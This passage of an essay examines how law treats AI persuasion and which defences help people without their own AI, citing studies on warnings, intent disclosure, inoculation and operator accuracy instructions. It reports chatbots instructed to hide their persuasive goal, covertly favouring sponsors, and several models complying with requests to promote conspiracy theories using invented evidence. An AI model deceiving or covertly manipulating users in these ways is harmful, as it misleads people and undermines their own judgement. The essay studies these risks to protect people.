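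Several US states have gone further on specific kinds of chatbot. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A newer California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind users known to be children to take breaks. Utah's 2025 law prohibits mental health chatbots from advertising a product in conversation unless they identify the advertisement and disclose any business relationship behind it. If that rule applied to every chatbot, it would cover much of the hidden steering in the purchase experiments.

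China's internet regulator proposed much broader rules for human-like AI in December 2025. The draft would forbid services from using emotional traps or misleading information to lead people into unreasonable decisions, and from making psychological control or addiction a design goal. A violation wouldn't require significant harm. The draft would also require companies to train these systems on data consistent with "core socialist values", so it would restrict private influence over what people value while protecting the state's influence.

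### Four cases

The table applies these laws to four kinds of persuasion. The verdicts are best guesses, since no court has ruled on cases like these.

| Case | Article 5 | Other EU law | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open campaign chatbot that uses true facts | Legal | Legal, perhaps with duties to name the sponsor | Legal |
| Hidden sponsorship of ordinary products | Usually legal | Illegal | Probably illegal |
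| False claims aimed at people in debt | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Slow change in values with no identifiable harm | Probably legal | Mostly legal | Probably legal |

Suppose a party's chatbot tells voters who runs it and which candidate it supports, then makes 40 accurate claims in ten minutes. This is close to the Commission's description of lawful persuasion. An objection that the facts are one-sided would fail because voting for a candidate isn't a significant harm. Consumer law doesn't apply because nobody is selling anything. The opposing party may have no comparable chatbot, but none of these laws prohibits such unequal capacity, which is the part of the persuasion argument that the law does least about.

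**Hidden sponsorship.** An assistant that secretly favours paying publishers is probably using a deceptive technique, and it can have a large effect on what people choose. EU Law Analysis (2025) also raises the concern that users trust general-purpose chatbots with every part of their lives, which gives companies emotional weaknesses to exploit covertly. But Article 5 doesn't apply if a reader only ends up with a different $7 novel, because that isn't significant harm. It might apply if the product were a bad pension. In both the EU and the US, consumer law covers most of the cases that Article 5 misses, because concealing a paid recommendation can mislead people about something that matters to their choice. Authorities still have to find out about the payment. If the sponsor is a political movement or a foreign government that wants to change users' opinions, consumer law mostly doesn't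 apply, and harm is just as hard to prove.

**False claims to people in debt.** Suppose a lender's AI finds people who can't pay their bills and falsely tells them that a very expensive loan will clear their debts. Both Article 5 bans apply, as do consumer law and often criminal fraud law. The lender might say that its system only looked for people likely to respond, not people in debt. That defence is weaker if the lender knew who was responding and did nothing. The law is clearest in this kind of case, but that was already true before the AI Act, and European fines are unlikely to deter gangs that run scams from Cambodia. The new bans may do more against companies that sell manipulative AI, because supplying such a system is illegal even before anyone uses it.

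**A slow change in values** is the hardest case. The household that wanted to restore wetlands talks to an AI for ten years and then leaves everything to the operator's cause. Recital 29 includes harms that build up over time, and the Commission counts effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. An authority could perhaps show that the AI used manipulative techniques, but it would still have to identify someone who was harmed. The family lived comfortably and approved of its new will, and the wetlands charity never had a right to the money.

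Inheritance law prohibits only a little more. Courts can set aside a will made under undue influence, but in the English case *Hall v Hall* (1868), the judge held that persuasion and appeals to affection are legitimate. Pressure invalidates a will only when it overpowers a person's wishes without convincing their judgement. An AI that spent ten years convincing the family would not break this rule. China's draft rules might cover this case if a regulator thought the bequest was an unreasonable decision.

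### Free speech

The law could cover more of these cases by dropping the harm requirement. The main objection is that this would give officials power over ordinary argument. A government that could punish a chatbot for changing people's values without harming anyone could use that power against religious groups, campaigners or the opposition. A ban would also deprive listeners of information they might want, including true information.

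In the US, such a law would probably be unconstitutional if it covered politics. Courts give political speech very strong protection, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held that a statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false. In 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds. Misleading commercial speech gets no such protection, which is one reason the US can regulate hidden product sponsorship much more easily than hidden political sponsorship.

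European law allows more restrictions if they are proportionate. When the European Parliament and Council added the bans on sexual imagery, they argued that the limits on expression were justified because the bans were "closely tailored", for instance to realistic images of identifiable people. Defenders of the manipulation bans can similarly argue that the harm requirement and the exception for lawful persuasion exclude most speech. I find this convincing as a defence of the current law. But the bans are so narrow that they don't cover the campaign chatbot or the household's AI, so their narrowness is no reason to think that people without AI are well protected.

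Disclosure rules avoid some of this conflict. Requiring a chatbot to say who pays for it and what it is trying to do doesn't stop anyone from making an argument, though US courts also limit compelled speech.

### Vagueness

Critics can also object that companies don't know what the bans cover. The Act doesn't define manipulative techniques, deceptive techniques, vulnerabilities or significant harm, and experts draw the lines differently. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* describes research by the legal scholar Théo Antunes, who distinguishes five forms of influence. Only persuasion has positive connotations, and he treats it as convincing people by logical reasoning. The Commission's version of lawful persuasion also includes appeals to emotion. A charity's chatbot that tells a true, moving story about one child would pass the Commission's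 test, but it might not count as persuasion for Antunes. Because fines can reach 7% of turnover, careful companies may avoid useful and harmless designs, while less careful ones may bet that nobody will prove a violation.

One argument for the law's open wording is that a precise list of forbidden techniques would be easy to get around, as the old bans on subliminal messages show. Another is that European consumer law has used similarly open language since 2005, and courts have gradually clarified its meaning. The second argument is good for purchases and loans, where an authority can compare what someone paid with what else was on offer. It is much weaker for slow changes in values, because there is no comparable record of what a person would have come to care about without the AI.

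## Defences for people without their own AI

Most one-sided persuasion is legal, so people without AI need defences of their own. The easiest to provide is a warning. In recent experiments, a warning of a few sentences removed about half of a chatbot's effect on political opinions. Stronger defences tend to require more resources or depend on someone else, such as a bank, a regulator or the company that runs the chatbot.

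### Warnings and intent disclosure

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot about politics, some participants read a warning that language models sound confident but aren't always accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. The chatbot then argued against the participant's view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1% (95% CI 36.8% to 59.5%).

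The result looks weaker when measured in points. The warning reduced the change by 2.06 points on average, and the average change without a warning was 8.42 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two averages weight the issues differently, so dividing one by the other isn't a proper estimate, but it is a reason to treat "half" as approximate. The comparison may also understate the warning's effect, because people who give a high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one the second time. Part of the 8.42 points may therefore not have been persuasion, and no warning could have prevented that part.

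Telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference, so the warning doesn't have to come from someone who knows the chatbot's instructions. A school or a newspaper could give it, and perhaps people could remind themselves. However, participants read the warning just before the conversation, and the experiments don't show how long it would have protected them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got a similar result by disclosing the chatbot's instructions. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that represented a policy campaign. Attitudes moved 12.6 points when participants saw no disclosure and 13.1 points when they saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. They moved only 6.3 points when participants saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

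When participants were told that the AI intended to persuade them, its effect was close to the 6.9 points that professional canvassers achieved in similar UK conversations. Disclosing intent might therefore bring AI down to roughly the level of a skilled human, which is about the most the strategy-stealing assumption could require. The comparison is loose, because the issues differed and nobody had warned participants about the canvassers.

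The AI label probably failed because it told people nothing new. Even without it, at least 98% of participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label. Labels on written messages did no better in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments for policies such as paying college athletes. The arguments moved support by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between participants told that an AI had written them, those told that a human expert had, and those told nothing about the author.

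Persuasion-knowledge theory, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, explains this pattern fairly well. According to the theory, people learn over their lives how others try to influence them, and use this knowledge once they recognise an attempt. A compliment means something different once the listener realises that it comes from a salesperson. Disclosure should therefore help when it reveals a purpose that people hadn't recognised, but do little when the purpose is already obvious or when it reveals only the kind of speaker.

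Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these responses after attitudes had changed, so they can't show that arguing back caused the smaller shift.

The benefit may wear off as people get used to the disclosure, as they have with cookie notices. Disclosures can also be false. The operator writes them, and a campaign that tells its chatbot to hide its goal has a reason to hide it in the disclosure too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

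Honest disclosures could even help dishonest operators, because people who are used to seeing a notice may trust a chatbot that doesn't have one. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with news headlines, where putting warnings on some false stories made the unmarked false stories seem more accurate.

### When warnings fail

Warnings seem to work less well when the AI is helping with a task than when it is openly arguing. In the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels together did not significantly change how many people chose a sponsored book.

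*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a more worrying result. In the study, 2,582 people wrote about social issues using an AI autocomplete that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and the effect was stronger than when people only read the same suggestions. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

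This may be because people who are writing have no opponent to argue with. The sentences on the screen feel like their own, so they may not recognise an attempt to persuade them, even if they know the tool is biased. If so, warnings would protect people least from the assistants they use for everyday work.

The timing and wording of a warning also affect whether people heed it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings more often when they interrupted a task than when they came at a quieter moment. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people making medical decisions followed wrong AI advice less when they read how often the AI was wrong than when they read how often it was right. Telling people that an AI is wrong one time in five may therefore protect them better than telling them it is 80% accurate.

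### Rejecting true information

Warnings also reduce the influence of AI that is telling the truth. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and instructed it to be persuasive but truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the other party, and the strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who gave up the misconception entirely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

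These participants wrote and argued more, the same response that seemed to protect people from the campaign chatbot. People respond this way whether or not the AI deserves it, so a persuader could exploit the response by warning them that a more honest source is biased. Such warnings take almost no resources, so people without AI can use them too, but if everyone does, everyone becomes harder to inform.

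General advice about misinformation can also make people doubt true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people. In the US and Poland, these generally made people more doubtful of both true and false claims. In Hong Kong, the effects were not significant. A week later, both effects had disappeared in the US.

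Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which is mildly encouraging. But they didn't test whether people who had read the warning would still accept an accurate correction.

### Inoculation

Inoculation, or prebunking, shows people weakened examples of a manipulative technique so that they recognise the real thing later. In the online game *Bad News*, players spread absurd misinformation on a simulated social network. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Inoculation with games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. On this evidence, inoculation is more discriminating than a warning, though some of the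 study's researchers have helped to develop the method.

Preparing people to resist misinformation needs repeating because the effect fades. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues gave people a text that prepared them for a misleading petition about climate science. The text's effect fell from 0.74 standard deviations at first to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect of the game *Bad News* started at 0.78 and was no longer significant after nine days. How much people remembered was the best predictor of how long the protection lasted.

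*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, a field study on Instagram, found more durable effects. People who had watched at least half of a 19-second video were 21 percentage points more likely to spot emotional manipulation in a headline, and the difference was 22 points five months later. Showing the video cost $8.25 per thousand views, which a small charity could afford. But only about 12% of the people it reached watched at least half of it, and about 1% of those answered the single question that measured the result.

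Learning to spot a manipulation technique also doesn't necessarily make people better at judging claims. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped participants identify it. They got better at telling truth from falsehood only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) reported that inoculation had limited effectiveness in a social media feed, where nobody asks users to look for manipulation.

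This method is hard to apply to persuasive AI. The AI's most effective political arguments tend to be long lists of facts, which may contain no fearmongering or insults to recognise. Inoculation against cherry-picked facts would be more relevant, but most of the evidence on inoculation comes from headlines, posts and videos, so it is unclear how well any version would work in a long conversation that is mostly helpful.

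### Refusing contact

Anyone can ignore a campaign's chatbot, and most people do. Governments can make refusal easier. For example, the US National Do Not Call Registry, which began in 2003, lets people opt out of telemarketing calls by registering once, and it holds more than 200 million phone numbers. However, political campaigns and charities are exempt, and criminals ignore it.

A similar registry for AI messages would place almost no burden on users and would work best against persuaders who care about the law. It would not protect people from an assistant they choose to consult, and cutting off contact more widely has the drawbacks that Christiano described.

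People could also ask a chatbot for short, slow replies. Limiting AI replies to the speed and length of human debaters' replies cut their persuasive effect by 4.2 points, but a chatbot working for someone else could ignore the request. A legal limit on speed and length would be harder to evade, but it would also hinder tutoring and translation.

### Waiting before acting

Waiting before acting is a defence in itself, because the effect of a conversation fades. In the 2025 UK experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If disclosing the persuader's intent first reduced the effect to 6.3 points, and the same share of that remained after a month, about 2.5 points would be left when the person acted. Nobody has tested disclosure and waiting together, and the calculation assumes that the persuader can't contact the person again during that month.

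Cooling-off periods give buyers a legal right to change their minds. Consumers in the EU have 14 days to cancel most online purchases, and Americans have three business days to cancel many sales made at their door. Few people seem to use these rights. In a 2014 survey by the legal scholar Jeff Sovern, US businesses reported that customers rarely cancelled.

In the eBook experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship afterwards, and some people then gave up their book, even in the group that had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout. A cooling-off period might therefore protect more people if it began with a message saying who had paid for the recommendation.

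A compulsory delay can protect people even when they don't notice that anything is wrong. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (2017) that US laws delaying handgun purchases by a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Anger and impulse are different from persuasion, but the result shows a short delay can change very serious decisions. Banks could delay large transfers, though this would inconvenience customers who really are in a hurry.

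### Rules fixed in advance

People can also restrict their own later choices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin studied a Philippine bank account that locked customers' savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. Of the customers offered the account, 28% accepted. After a year, average savings among everyone offered it, including those who declined, had grown by about 80 percentage points more than in the control group.

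The household that cares about wetlands could use the same idea. It could put its money in a trust whose purpose it can change only after a year's delay and a meeting with two relatives who don't use the same assistant. Unlike an irrevocable trust, this would still let the household respond if the wetlands turned out to be beyond saving. Setting it up requires only a lawyer's help. But an AI that talks to the household for ten years can easily outlast a one-year delay, and it may also talk to the relatives.

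Simpler rules, such as never buying anything during the conversation in which an assistant recommended it, are free to follow. But they are easier to break, particularly when the assistant can suggest a good reason for an exception.

### Acting together

Most voters don't have time to hear both sides of every question, but they can rely on a small group that does this for them. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen randomly selected voters spend several days questioning supporters and opponents of a ballot measure, then write one page for the official voters' pamphlet. In 2010, John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues tested a page about a measure on mandatory prison sentences and found that voters who read it became much less likely to support the measure.

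The measure passed anyway, probably in part because many voters never read the page. The method also needs a public budget and an authority willing to publish the result. Persuaders could also find it easier to win over two dozen panellists than a whole state, so organisers would have to know who was contacting the panel.

**Unions** have a longer relationship with their members than a panel has with its readers. In *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018), James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson compared neighbouring counties on either side of US state borders. They found that right-to-work laws, which weaken unions, reduced the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 3.5 percentage points. That is far more than the average effect of campaign contact. Unions also provide money and help people to vote, so persuasion can't explain the whole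 drop.

A union could buy one good AI system for thousands of members who couldn't each afford one. This would spread the high fixed costs that put separate households at a disadvantage. But the union would then be a well-equipped persuader itself, and its interests wouldn't always match its members'.

**Consumer bodies** can make a good choice easier without having to persuade people that it is good. In 2018, the British energy regulator Ofgem ran a trial with 50,000 customers who had stayed on expensive default tariffs. It arranged for a switching service to negotiate a cheaper deal and offer it to them. About 22% switched, compared with about 3% of customers who received no offer. The trial needed the customers' existing supplier to cooperate, which a regulator can demand but a group of customers usually can't. This approach is much better suited to energy bills, where nearly everyone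 wants a lower price, than to questions on which people want different things.

**Spending caps** limit the richer side directly. In *Money and Politics* (2022), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and colleagues studied spending limits on Brazilian mayoral campaigns. Stricter limits brought in more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made incumbents less likely to win re-election.

Spending caps may do less to limit AI persuasion, because each conversation costs so little. If AI wins up to twice as many voters for the same money, as the estimates Simon cites suggest, a campaign with AI keeps that advantage even when both sides spend the maximum. A cap on the number of conversations would address this, but enforcing it would require counting them. US law is also an obstacle, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress can't limit what campaigns spend.

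### Relying on whoever runs the model

The companies that build and run chatbots could protect far more people than any of these groups can. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested one way to do this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it.

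| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |

With or without its usual safeguards, GPT-4o was about as good at increasing people's belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it, and participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief by roughly two-thirds, while its rebuttals remained about as effective.

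Part of the improvement came from the accurate version not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, mostly by arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion.

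Suppliers can build this behaviour into a model. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, raising belief by 16 to 23 points. For each of these three models, at least 40% of the claims it made in support of the theories were false.

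People without their own AI depend on a chatbot's operator to keep it accurate, because they can't see its instructions and have trouble inferring them from its answers. The operator can add an instruction to be accurate and later remove it. Persuaders can also choose their model. If three out of four suppliers allow deception, a dishonest campaign will use one of those three, so a strict supplier mainly protects the users of its own assistant.

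Corrections worked well in these experiments. After the first experiment, a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the researchers knew exactly what the first AI had said and had the participants' attention. Corrections like this also need an operator willing to run them, and a campaign that had ordered the deception would have no reason to do so.

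Experience with AI may help people resist persuasion a little. Frequent users changed their minds less than others, so people who rarely use AI may be more exposed. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more.

### Persuasion with true facts

An instruction to be accurate works well against conspiracy theories because they are nearly always false. An AI system that checked claims against the web rated 91% of the theories in these experiments as false, so a model that sticks to the evidence soon has trouble arguing for them. But the minimum wage debate has plenty of true facts on each side, so a model could argue either side without saying anything a fact-checker would correct.

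| Defence | Who has to cooperate | Effect on true but one-sided persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Nobody | Reduces it |
| Intent disclosure | The operator, or a regulator that can check | Reduces it |
| Inoculation | Someone to teach it and repeat it | Probably small, unless it covers selective facts |
| Waiting | Nobody, or a bank to enforce it | Reduces it if contact stops |
| Citizens' panel | A public authority | Supplies the missing side |
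| Instruction to be accurate | The operator | Leaves much of it intact |

Warnings, disclosure and delay can make true arguments less persuasive because none of them depends on spotting a falsehood. For the same reason, they don't help people tell a selective case from a fair one. A voter who hears 40 true claims in favour of rent control and gives them half the weight still hasn't heard any of the arguments against it.

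Only someone who presents the other side can fix that. On public questions, a citizens' panel or a good newspaper can do so for many people at once, but nobody convenes a panel about one family's will. The family could ask its assistant for the best case against the change it is considering, but the assistant's operator would control how strong that case was. An independent adviser or a well-informed friend could do better, even with far fewer facts, if the family asked before signing anything.
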